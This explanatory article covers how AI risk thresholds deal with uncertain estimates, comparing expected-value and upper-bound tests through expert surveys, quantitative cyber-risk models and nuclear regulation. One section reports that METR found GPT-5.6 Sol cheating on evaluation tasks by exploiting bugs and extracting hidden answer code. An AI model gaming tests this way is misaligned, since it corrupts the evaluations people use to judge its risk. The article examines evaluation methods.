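# Uncertainty in AI risk thresholds: testing expected harm or the upper bound of a confidence interval

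## Risk thresholds and the problem of an uncertain estimate

In AI safety, a risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a developer or regulator will tolerate. Companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of their day) have promised to set limits of this general kind and to hold back any model that would exceed them. To keep this promise, a company must compare the limit with an estimate of the model's risk. The limit can be exact, but the estimate is usually a range, and often a wide one.

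The comparison is easy if the whole range lies on one side of the limit, but if the limit falls inside the range, the company needs a further rule. One option is to compare the average of the estimate with the limit. Another, which looks stricter, is to require that the top of the range also be below the limit.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

ISO 31000, a general standard for managing organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. Safety engineers use the narrower definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives priority to the narrower definition because it puts the protection of human life first. That definition is also the relevant one here.

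Older industries have thresholds that fit this definition closely. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The severity is a lost aircraft, near enough, and the likelihood is a number with a unit. British nuclear regulators use two figures: a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. An AI counterpart might say that a model must not raise the yearly probability of a cyber-attack costing more than $1 billion by more than one percentage point. (The example is invented.)

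Frontier AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead of risk thresholds. A capability threshold is a stated level of model ability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop, and it serves as a proxy for risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, contains a typical one. In its second version, a model reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. This threshold describes what a model can do, but it includes no probability that anyone will use the model that way and no figure for the damage.

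In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's wording with that of other large developers and found that explicit probabilities were generally missing. Some frameworks did contain numbers. Magic, a company that builds coding models, set one of its limits at a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks for an expert attacker. xAI defined a catastrophic misuse event as one with more than 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. But a number alone does not make a risk threshold. xAI's figures specify the severity of an event but do not, by themselves, specify its likelihood.

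A model can have an alarming capability but pose little risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that teaches novices about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If those novices have almost no chance of obtaining the material, the risk might be tolerable. The paper still recommends a conservative limit on the capability, because nobody has a reliable estimate of that chance.

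Companies prefer capability thresholds as a proxy for risk thresholds, and the *Issue Brief* on thresholds from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives mainly practical reasons. Aviation regulators can draw on empirical data and on failure modes that engineers understand well. AI has little historical data and may fail in unprecedented ways, and its effects depend on social interactions that are hard to model. Capabilities are easier to measure than risk, so the Forum describes capability thresholds as a compromise between risk thresholds and limits on the computing power used in training, which are even easier to check but less closely tied to harm.

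Uncertainty remains under this compromise. Testers still have to estimate how capable a model is, or how much it helps people, from a limited number of trials or expert opinions, so the number they report also has a range around it.

### The Seoul commitments

Much of the current activity on thresholds stems from a voluntary pledge that sixteen organisations, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, in France. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archive copy of the full text.

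Two of its paragraphs are relevant to uncertain estimates. In the second, the companies promise to set out thresholds at which they would consider severe risks intolerable unless adequately mitigated, to assess whether a model has crossed them, and to monitor how close it is to crossing them. They are to take input from trusted actors, including their home governments where appropriate, and to explain how they chose the thresholds.

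Under the fourth paragraph, companies are to have processes for continuing development and deployment only if they judge that "residual risks would stay below the thresholds". Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. In the extreme case, where no safeguard can bring a model's risk below the thresholds, the signatories commit not to develop or deploy it at all. Risk above a threshold is intolerable in the sense that the developer must reduce it before going further.

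The commitments let a company define its threshold through capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other factors, as long as it is possible to assess whether the threshold has been breached. They also do not specify how sure the company must be that the risk is below the threshold. A developer could say that it judges the residual risk to be acceptable under this wording if its best estimate is just under the threshold, or if it has much stronger evidence that rules out nearly every value above it.

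At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Six of the companies that had committed to publishing a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not yet done so at the time of Jackson and colleagues' survey.

### Mean, median, percentile and interval

Suppose a developer wants to know how much a new model helps novices with a dangerous laboratory task. The developer would measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a harmful task with the model than without it. The baseline for comparison is often an ordinary internet search. If 2 percent of novices succeed with the internet alone and 12 percent succeed with the model as well, the uplift is 10 percentage points.

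The developer asks eleven specialists, separately, what the uplift would be. In order of size, their answers in percentage points are:

2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10, 13, 22, 30

The developer has no reason to trust one specialist more than another, so every answer gets the same weight.

The **mean** is the sum of the answers divided by the number of answers, which here is 110/11 = 10. When the values are possible outcomes with different probabilities, the **expected value** is the sum of each value multiplied by its probability. The mean is the simplest case, in which every value has equal weight.

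The **median** is the middle answer, which here is 7, since five specialists gave a lower figure and five a higher one. The mean is above the median because the two largest answers raise it. If the most worried specialist had said 96 instead of 30, the sum would have been 176 and the mean 16, but the median would still have been 7.

A **percentile** marks a position in the ordered list. The 90th percentile is the value with 90 percent of the others below it. In a list of eleven, that is the tenth answer, 22, since nine of the other ten are smaller. By the same count the 10th percentile is the second answer, 3, and the median is the 50th percentile. (Statistical software follows slightly different conventions for short lists. In long ones the differences hardly matter.)

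An **interval** is a range between two percentiles. The range from the 10th percentile to the 90th, 3 to 22, is an 80 percent interval because it leaves out roughly a tenth of the values at each end. Its upper bound is 22. An interval gets narrower as it leaves out more values, so the 60 percent interval, from the 20th percentile to the 80th, runs only from 4 to 13. Intervals computed from an experiment or a probability model have more exact meanings than these, which only describe the spread of eleven people's opinions.

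### Two tests in one sentence

A paper by Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity lists principles for setting AI thresholds. One principle is to account for uncertainty, and it includes two ways to decide whether a model is under the limit. A developer can check whether "the mean value of uplift is less than the threshold", or whether the upper end of the confidence interval, a range that researchers compute around a measured effect, is less than the threshold.

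A model passes an expected-value test if the mean of the risk estimate is below the limit. It passes an upper-bound test only if the upper end of a stated confidence interval is below the limit.

Suppose the developer in the example had set its limit at 15 percentage points of uplift before it consulted anyone. The model would pass the expected-value test, because the mean of the eleven answers is 10, but fail the upper-bound test, because the upper end of the 80 percent interval is 22.

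| Figure compared with the limit of 15 | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | Pass |
| Upper end of the 80 percent interval | 22 | Fail |
| Upper end of the 60 percent interval | 13 | Pass |

The specialists, their answers and the limit are the same in every row. The arithmetic is correct throughout, and the only disagreement about what the model can do is the spread in the specialists' answers. The verdict depends on which feature of the estimate the developer compares with the limit. The last row also shows that an upper-bound test has no fixed meaning until someone specifies the interval. Raman and colleagues give no confidence level in the sentence that introduces the test.

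They also do not choose between the two tests. They say the choice should depend on "the statistical approach and risk assessment design", but do not say which design would call for which test. Elsewhere in the paper, they urge developers to err on the side of safety and to leave a margin below the level they regard as intolerable. This advice may fit the upper-bound test better, but they do not draw the connection.

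Raman and colleagues word both tests in terms of uplift rather than harm. To estimate harm from uplift, an analyst also has to estimate how many people would attempt the task, whether they could obtain what they need, and how much damage a success would do. An analyst can still compare a mean or an upper end with a limit when the number is expected deaths or dollars lost, but each added estimate brings more uncertainty, so the range may be far wider. Raman and colleagues warn that for rare or novel catastrophes, an estimate of risk may not help to draw a clear line at all and may suggest only "a very broad plausible range".

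Raman and colleagues have some hope of controlling such ranges. Under the same principle, they recommend standardised scales, in particular severity scales, which grade harm into levels defined by a measure such as the number of deaths (0 to 10, 11 to 100, and so on). They expect developers and regulators to widely adopt these scales, along with probabilistic risk assessment, a method that other high-risk industries use to map the likelihood and severity of accidents. They think both can help to "calibrate the uncertainties" in risk estimates across different types of harm. They acknowledge that neither has been used widely or uniformly for AI, and they do not recommend any single framework as sufficient by itself. The principle does not address whether a common severity scale can reduce uncertainty about likelihood.

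They also write that a risk threshold should be specific enough that several evaluators with access to the same resources would agree on whether a model has crossed it. A threshold that doesn't specify whether to test the mean or the upper bound can fail this requirement. In the invented case, two evaluators could use the same limit of 15 points and the same eleven answers and still report opposite results, because one tested the mean and the other tested the upper bound.

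## What the interval around a risk estimate covers

A confidence interval covers only the kinds of error included in its calculation. In a trial of a model's uplift, the interval usually reflects chance differences in which novices signed up, but not the possibility that the testers prompted the model badly or that real attackers differ from volunteers. Two evaluators who agree to test the upper end of a 95 percent interval could therefore still reach opposite verdicts if they include different kinds of error.

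### Confidence intervals and credible intervals

Suppose 12 of 100 novices complete a dangerous task with a model's help. The success rate in the trial is 12 percent, but a different hundred novices would probably have given a slightly different figure. The usual approximation for a 95 percent interval is

0.12 ± 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 100)

which runs from 5.6 to 18.4 percent. This is a **confidence interval**: a range from a method that covers the true value in a stated share of repeated studies. If many teams ran the same trial with fresh novices and did the same calculation, about 95 percent of their intervals would contain the true rate. The figure of 95 percent describes the method. It is not the probability that the true rate lies between 5.6 and 18.4 percent, although people often read it that way.

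A **credible interval** contains the true value with a stated probability, given a statistical model, the data and a prior. The prior is a probability distribution describing what the analyst believed about the rate before the trial. If the analyst initially treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, the 95 percent credible interval for the same trial is about 7 to 20 percent. An analyst who had seen 5 successes out of 100 in an earlier trial of a similar AI model, and gave that trial full weight, would get an interval of about 5 to 13 percent.

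The same 12 successes therefore give an upper end of 18, 20 or 13 percent. A large trial would bring the three figures closer together, because the data would outweigh the prior. For rare catastrophes there is hardly any data, so the upper end depends heavily on the prior.

### Chance in the world and lack of knowledge

Even if everyone knows that an attack has a 5 percent probability of happening in any given year, nobody can say whether it will happen next year, and further research will not help. Risk analysts call this uncertainty aleatory, meaning that it comes from chance in the world.

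Now suppose an attack's yearly probability is either 0.1 percent or 9.9 percent, and the evidence favors neither. The average is again 5 percent, but here a good study might show which figure is right. Analysts call this uncertainty epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge.

An interval for the yearly probability has no width for the well-understood attack, but it runs from 0.1 to 9.9 percent for the other one. An interval for next year's damage would have to cover both a quiet year and a disaster, even for the well-understood attack. A developer who reports "the upper bound of the risk" needs to say which quantity the interval is for.

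Paté-Cornell (1996), in *Uncertainties in risk analysis*, set out six levels of analytical sophistication for treating uncertainty. The fullest treatment is a two-tier analysis, with one tier for chance and the other for lack of knowledge about the probabilities. Such an analysis can be complex and costly, so Paté-Cornell also discussed when it is worth doing. She considered it an unavoidable difficulty that someone has to turn scientific evidence and expert judgement into probability distributions. The National Academies' *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) similarly separates variability from uncertainty about models and their parameters. It recommends a mix of statistics and expert judgement because most environmental decisions involve all three.

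### Sampling error and missed capabilities

A larger study reliably reduces only the sampling error in an estimate. Quadrupling the number of participants halves the width of the confidence interval. If the trial had included 400 novices and 48 had succeeded, the success rate would still have been 12 percent, but the interval would have run from 8.8 to 15.2 percent.

The same is true of tasks, although it is easy to enlarge the wrong sample. A tester who runs a model 100 times on the same 40 tasks learns its success rate on those tasks very precisely, but she needs more tasks to learn much about how it would do on others of the same kind.

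A larger sample does not reveal capabilities that the testing failed to bring out. A model's score depends on the prompts, software tools and time that the testers gave it. If a model solves 30 percent of a certain kind of problem with basic tools but would solve 50 percent with better ones, a test on 1,000 problems with the basic tools might well give a confidence interval of 27 to 33 percent. Testing another 10,000 problems with the same tools would narrow the interval around 30 percent, but it would still exclude 50 percent.

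This error mostly makes risk estimates too low. Testers who miss a capability will underestimate what an attacker with more patience or better tools could do, so the true figure is more likely to lie above the interval than below it. The reported interval normally doesn't reflect this.

### METR's three estimates for one model

Analysts also have to choose a model of how their data relate to the quantity they care about, and this choice can matter much more than the sampling error they report. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found an extreme case when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

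METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon. The 50 percent time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR tried to measure this for GPT-5.6 Sol on its usual suite of software tasks, it detected more cheating than it had with any other public model tested with the same type of agent software. Cheating means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

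METR's estimate depends on what one does with these attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The standard method gives an estimate of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Both of the other estimates lie outside that interval, and 11.3 hours lies just below the interval for the discarded case. Two other scoring rules multiply the central estimate by more than six and more than twenty, so a reader who saw only the first row would mistake 40 hours for a cautious upper bound.

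Each rule has problems. If METR counts cheating as failure, it may understate the ability of a model that could also have solved the task honestly. If it counts cheating as success, it gives credit for finding flaws in a test, which may be of no use on a real project. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval in that row is 11,400 hours, or more than a year of continuous work. More runs without cheating would narrow that interval, but METR would still have to decide how to score the runs with cheating. METR adds that the wording of the instructions and the prompts in its own software can affect how often a model cheats, so the amount of cheating depends partly on the test design.

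METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. (OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.) METR may well be right about the threshold, but none of the intervals reflects the evidence it relied on.

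### How a risk model turns ranges into a distribution

A time horizon is a measure of capability. To estimate harm, a quantitative risk model chains together the further inputs that this requires:

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × probability of success × damage per success

Take an invented attack for which each input has just two possible values, both equally likely. There are either 100 or 300 attempts a year, the probability of success is either 1 or 3 percent, and a success costs either $1 million or $3 million. If all three inputs are low, the expected yearly harm is 100 × 0.01 × $1 million = $1 million. Each input that is high instead of low multiplies the result by three. If the inputs vary independently, the eight combinations give:

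| Expected yearly harm | Probability |
|---|---|
| $1 million | 1/8 |
| $3 million | 3/8 |
| $9 million | 3/8 |
| $27 million | 1/8 |

The mean is $8 million, and the 70 percent interval (15th to 85th percentile) is $3 million to $9 million. Multiplying the three high values would give $27 million, which is a far more cautious estimate than any one of those values is on its own.

Real inputs can take any value in a range, so an analyst can't list every combination. In Monte Carlo sampling, a computer instead draws a random value for each input from its distribution, multiplies the values together, records the result and repeats this thousands of times. The results form an output distribution, from which the analyst can calculate a mean, a median or any percentile. More draws make these figures more stable but add no information about the attackers.

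### SaferAI's models of AI-enabled cyber-attacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to nine kinds of cyber-attack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Many of the researchers work at SaferAI, a research organisation that promotes quantitative risk management. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the general method.

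Each model has four main factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the economic damage from a success. To estimate the probability of success, the team split each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics. An attack succeeds only if every step does. The team first used historical data and case studies to estimate baselines for a world in which attackers get no real benefit from AI. A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline.

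The team then asked 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate how AI changes these figures, and nine agreed. They worked on just one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. The experts looked at benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty and estimated, for example, how likely an attacker would be to complete a certain step with help from a model that could solve a given task. For each question they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and gave a second set of estimates. Even this one scenario had ten factors and five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to provide 50 sets of numbers.

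Human experts were too slow and expensive for the other eight scenarios, so the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, to simulate five experts with different backgrounds. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected yearly damage was higher with the best AI systems of late 2025 than without AI. Phishing by amateurs had the largest relative increase. The distributions generally widened as the assumed AI capabilities grew, and no single factor accounted for most of the uncertainty.

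Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large businesses. Murray and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. The simulated experts thought that current AI tools might create friction for skilled attackers. They also often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than those in the baseline, and this alone can lower a mean. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the team used a distribution whose mean is

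(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the most likely number of attackers is 20 and the range is 10 to 90, the mean is 30. Narrowing the range to 10 to 30 lowers the mean to 20, even though the most likely number is unchanged. An apparent reduction in risk can therefore come partly from an estimator leaving out the upper tail.

Human and simulated experts both assessed the ransomware scenario for small businesses. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts predicted much larger increases in total risk, sometimes more than ten times as large. Their distribution also had such a heavy upper tail that more than three-quarters of the sampled values were below the mean.

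The output describes uncertainty about the average yearly damage, not how much the damage would vary from year to year. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount, and that experts find it hard to account for rare, extreme losses when they estimate an average. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, which they offer mainly so that others can see which assumptions to dispute.

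### Inputs that rise and fall together

A common objection to such models is that they treat their inputs as independent when they are not. In the invented example, suppose the three inputs are either all low or all high, which could happen if lucrative attacks attracted more criminals and more skilled ones. Each input still has the same two values with the same probabilities, but the expected yearly harm is now either $1 million or $27 million, with equal probability.

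Accounting for dependence raises the mean from $8 million to $14 million and widens the 70 percent interval from $3–9 million to $1–27 million. An analyst who assumed independence would have reported an upper bound of $9 million despite a 50 percent chance that the true figure was $27 million. More Monte Carlo draws would have made the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

Dependence can also narrow the range. Businesses that lose a lot of money may spend more on security, so high damage would go with a low probability that an attack succeeds. Assuming independence could then make the interval too wide. The analyst can't tell whether the interval is too wide or too narrow without information about how the inputs are related.

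Murray and colleagues deal with part of the problem. In each Monte Carlo run, their program picks one expert at random and takes all the inputs from that person's answers, so a pessimistic expert's high estimates stay together. The experts also estimated the probability of each step given that the previous step had succeeded. This matters because if each of five steps succeeds in 90 percent of attempts, the whole attack could succeed in anywhere from 50 to 90 percent of them, depending on how often the failures fall on the same attempts.

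But within one expert's answers, the program still draws the number of attackers separately from other quantities, such as the damage per attack. The team could model the relationships between these quantities explicitly, but then the experts would have to estimate more numbers, and they might do it badly.

A deeper version of the objection is that the output interval leaves out uncertainty about the model's structure, which the modellers chose. If experts agree on the answers to all the narrow questions but disagree about the total risk, they must disagree about how to combine those answers. Modellers could instead ask the experts directly about total yearly damage, which lets them allow for reactions by attackers and defenders as they see fit. But the experts may then each have a different scenario in mind, and nobody can see where their disagreement comes from. Asking both kinds of question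 and comparing the results would at least show how much the estimate depends on the structure.

### Disagreement among experts

An expert's own range may not be a good guide to how far that expert could be wrong. In SaferAI's study, one would hope that people whose best guess was far from the group's average would also give wide ranges. Murray and colleagues checked this by calculating a correlation for each expert, on which 1 would mean that the two always rose together. The results ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts were outliers and confident at the same time. (One gave a figure three times lower than the baseline that the team had supplied, apparently without having taken the baseline into account.)

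*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a much larger exercise, surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk and averaged their opinions. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

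For each risk in which they claimed expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, to express what they expected over the next five years. They did this once for a "business as usual" scenario and once for a scenario in which governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. 120 people rated the risk from AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception, cyber-offence and weapons development.

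Under business as usual, the mean probability of catastrophic harm (such as more than a million deaths) from dangerous capabilities was 21.5 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 16.9 to 26.4 percent. With pragmatic mitigation, the mean fell to 12 percent. Eighteen of the 24 risks had a mean of at least 10 percent under business as usual, and all 24 stayed at or above 5 percent with mitigation.

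It would be natural to read the interval as a statement that the probability of catastrophe is between 16.9 and 26.4 percent. That reading is wrong. Saeri and colleagues calculated the interval by bootstrapping, which means that a computer repeatedly draws a new panel at random from the actual answers, with repeats allowed, and works out the mean each time. The interval shows how much the panel's average might have differed with another draw of similar experts. In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues say that the figures summarise the experts' beliefs and are not calibrated real-world frequencies. (They call the intervals "confidence" intervals in the main text and "credible" intervals in a supplement, so the label alone is not much help.)

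Suppose, as an extreme case, that 60 of the 120 experts had answered 1 percent and the other 60 had answered 42 percent. The mean would be 21.5 percent, as in the real study, and the usual formula would give a 95 percent interval for the mean of about 17.8 to 25.2 percent, which would contain none of the experts' answers.

The real answers also varied widely. If all 120 experts rated this risk, an interval of that width implies a standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the mean) of around 27 percentage points, which is larger than the mean. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about how much probability to give to catastrophic outcomes. If a panel four times as large disagreed just as much, its interval would narrow to roughly 19 to 24 percent.

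A larger panel also would not correct a bias that its members share. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and each person rated only the risks they specialised in. Saeri and colleagues also cite evidence that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. They describe their results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. That gives some support to the general scale of the estimates, but a tenth of 21.5 percent is about 2 percent, far below the bottom of the interval.

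The probability of at least one catastrophe also depends on whether the risks are independent. Eighteen independent risks of 10 percent each would give an 85 percent chance of at least one catastrophe, but if all 18 always occurred together, the chance would be only 10 percent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined probability, and they warn against inferring that it is high, since the catastrophes are probably correlated.

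### Scenarios nobody listed

A risk model gives no weight to events its designers did not include. Murray and colleagues chose their nine scenarios partly for their historical prevalence and left out combinations of attacker and target that seemed unrealistic. These are sensible ways to keep the work manageable, but they favour attacks that resemble past ones. The team says that modelling a completely novel AI-enabled attack would require a different approach. It also acknowledges that nine narrow scenarios are not enough to estimate the change in total cyber risk, which someone deciding whether to release an AI model would want to know.

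The Delphi study started from a broader list of 24 categories, drawn from a review of 74 earlier frameworks. Saeri and colleagues note that some catastrophic scenarios still do not fit neatly into any of these categories.

If the estimates for the listed scenarios are correct, a missing source of harm can only make the total higher. Asking a thousand experts about the same nine attacks would produce a very precise estimate for those nine, but it would still leave out the missing harm. It would be better to ask the extra experts what is missing. Each plausible answer would give the modellers another scenario to estimate, which might well raise the upper bound for total harm.

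## The expected-value test

To apply the expected-value test, an analyst lists the values that the risk could have (r₁, r₂ and so on) and gives each one a probability (w₁, w₂ and so on) according to how plausible it is. If the threshold is T, the model passes when the mean is below it:

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … < T

The risk and the threshold must be in the same unit, such as expected deaths per year.

These probabilities must come from a distribution like the one behind a credible interval, not from a confidence interval, so the mean depends on the prior. In the invented trial in which 12 of 100 novices succeeded, the mean success rate is about 13 percent for an analyst who initially treats every rate as equally likely, and about 9 percent for one who gives full weight to an earlier trial with 5 successes out of 100.

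### One event with an uncertain probability

Take again the attack whose yearly probability is either 0.1 percent or 9.9 percent, with evidence that favours neither figure. The chance that it happens next year is

0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.099 = 0.05

or 5 percent. Imagine 1,000 countries in this position. In about 500 of them the probability is 0.1 percent, and together they would suffer 0.5 attacks on average. The other 500 would suffer 49.5. That makes 50 attacks among 1,000 countries, the same number as if the probability had been 5 percent in every country.

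The general rule, which mathematicians call the law of total probability, is

chance of the event = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … = mean of p

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the possible probabilities of the event. The spread of these values does not appear in the result. If the attack would cost $200 million, the expected harm is $10 million whether its probability is exactly 5 percent or is equally likely to be 0.1 or 9.9 percent. A developer who wants only to minimise expected harm therefore has no reason to treat the two cases differently.

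The mathematics is not in dispute, but the argument also relies on premises that people can reject, including that the analyst can put probabilities on the possible values of p. Raman and colleagues suggest in a footnote that subjective probabilities could help capture the uncertainty when experts disagree on how to estimate likelihoods. Others doubt that such numbers mean much when there is almost no evidence.

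The example also assumes that the damage does not depend on p. Suppose the attack would cost $100 million if its probability is 0.1 percent and $300 million if it is 9.9 percent. The average cost is still $200 million, but the expected harm is now $14.9 million. The mean of p is no longer enough to calculate expected harm, so the analyst has to multiply probability by cost in each case before averaging.

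The premise that expected harm is all that matters is more controversial. It implies that a 1 in 100 chance of 1,000 deaths is just as bad as 10 certain deaths. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that a threshold can consist of a single pair of likelihood and severity values, such as an expected value, or of several pairs. Regulators seem to use several pairs much more often, at least for deaths. For example, a regulator might allow a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills ten or more people, but only a 1 in a million yearly chance of one that kills 1,000 or more.

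A regulator who is especially averse to large accidents can still average over uncertain probabilities. For each level of severity, the regulator can take the mean of the possible probabilities as the chance of an accident and compare it with the limit for that level.

### Many exposures

The result for a single year does not apply to every question about a longer period. The table compares the two attacks over 20 years, assuming that p stays the same and nobody reacts to an attack.

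| Over 20 years | Probability known to be 5 percent | Probability either 0.1 or 9.9 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of attacks | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one attack | 64 percent | 45 percent |
| Chance of four or more attacks | 1.6 percent | 6.5 percent |

Uncertainty about p makes a period with no attacks more likely, because the true probability may be tiny. It also makes a run of attacks more likely, because the true probability may be nearly 10 percent in all 20 years. The chance of no attack in n years is the mean of (1 − p)ⁿ, which is never smaller than the same expression calculated from the mean of p.

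If each attack does the same amount of damage, expected harm depends only on the expected number of attacks, and the mean of p is still enough to calculate it. If the first attack would destroy something irreplaceable and later ones would add little, uncertainty about p lowers the expected harm. If hospitals could cope with one attack but not with four, uncertainty may raise it. In the last two cases, an analyst must calculate the harm for the whole period under each value of p and average the results.

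A regulator who approves many AI models faces a similar problem. If the errors in the estimates are unrelated, some estimates will be too high and others too low, and the total harm will probably be fairly close to the sum of the means. But if every developer relies on the same mistaken assumption about attackers, the estimates will all be too high or all be too low.

In practice, people can also learn from events. If the attack happens in the first year, the probability that p is 9.9 percent rises from 50 to 99 percent, and a developer could withdraw the model unless it had published the weights. If everyone already knew that p was 5 percent, an attack would teach them nothing about p.

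### Why the median will not do

The median is attractive because a few extreme answers hardly affect it, but for the same reason it can be a very poor estimate of the chance of an event. Suppose the analyst now gives 0.1 percent a probability of 60 percent, and 9.9 percent a probability of 40 percent. The median of p is 0.1 percent. The chance of an attack is

0.6 × 0.001 + 0.4 × 0.099 = 0.0402

or about 4 percent, which is 40 times the median.

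Risk estimates often have this lopsided shape, as the human experts' estimates did in SaferAI's ransomware study.

Adding medians also doesn't generally give the median of the total. Suppose each of three independent kinds of attack has a 60 percent chance of causing no damage and a 40 percent chance of causing $10 million. The median damage from each is zero, but the median of the total is $10 million. The mean for each is $4 million, and the mean of the total is $12 million. The mean of the total always equals the sum of the means, even if the attacks aren't independent.

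The expected-value test is useful for a developer who wants to limit total harm. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies can express different risks, such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons, in the same unit and so distribute their safety efforts more consistently. They acknowledge that companies could get this benefit from risk estimates alone, without setting thresholds.

### Mean uplift and expected harm

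A test of mean uplift, the version Raman and colleagues describe, is equivalent to a test of expected harm only if harm is proportional to uplift.

Suppose a model's uplift, measured in arbitrary units, is 1 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1, and harm grows with the square of uplift. The mean uplift is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9

and the harm at this uplift is 1.9², or about 3.6. The mean harm is

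0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 10² = 10.9

which is three times as much. If the limit on harm were 5, a developer who used the mean uplift would pass the model even though its expected harm was more than double the limit.

Harm might grow in this way if an attack has two difficult steps and the model makes success at each more likely by the same factor. Doubling the chance of success at each step makes the attack four times as likely to succeed. The calculation is the same if there is no uncertainty but a tenth of the users get ten times as much help as the rest. Averaging the help over all users would then understate the danger.

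Calculating harm from the mean uplift can also overstate expected harm. If attackers have only enough material for a few attempts, each increase in uplift may add less harm than the last. For example, if harm grows with the square root of uplift, the harm at the mean uplift would be about 1.4, but the mean harm would be 1.2.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on those capability thresholds. A company that does this can still make the same mistake. In the squared example, a limit of 5 on harm corresponds to an uplift of about 2.2. The mean uplift of 1.9 is below that, so the model would pass. To avoid the error, the company has to calculate the harm for each possible uplift and then average the results.

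### The nuclear precedent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used a form of the expected-value test for decades. *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, an NRC guide for operators who want to change a nuclear plant's approved design or operation, gives the example of testing some valves less often. The operator estimates how much the change would increase the frequency of core damage, a severe reactor accident.

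| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Considers it, usually without a calculation of the plant's total core damage frequency |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the total can reasonably be shown to be below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Would not normally consider it |

The NRC applies a parallel set of figures, each ten times lower, to large early releases of radioactive material.

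Operators compare the mean of their calculated distribution with these figures. In the guide, the NRC justifies using the mean by how it developed the guidelines, rather than by a general theory of decisions. In a staff paper, the NRC (1997) likewise specified that operators should compare mean estimates with the limit on a plant's total risk.

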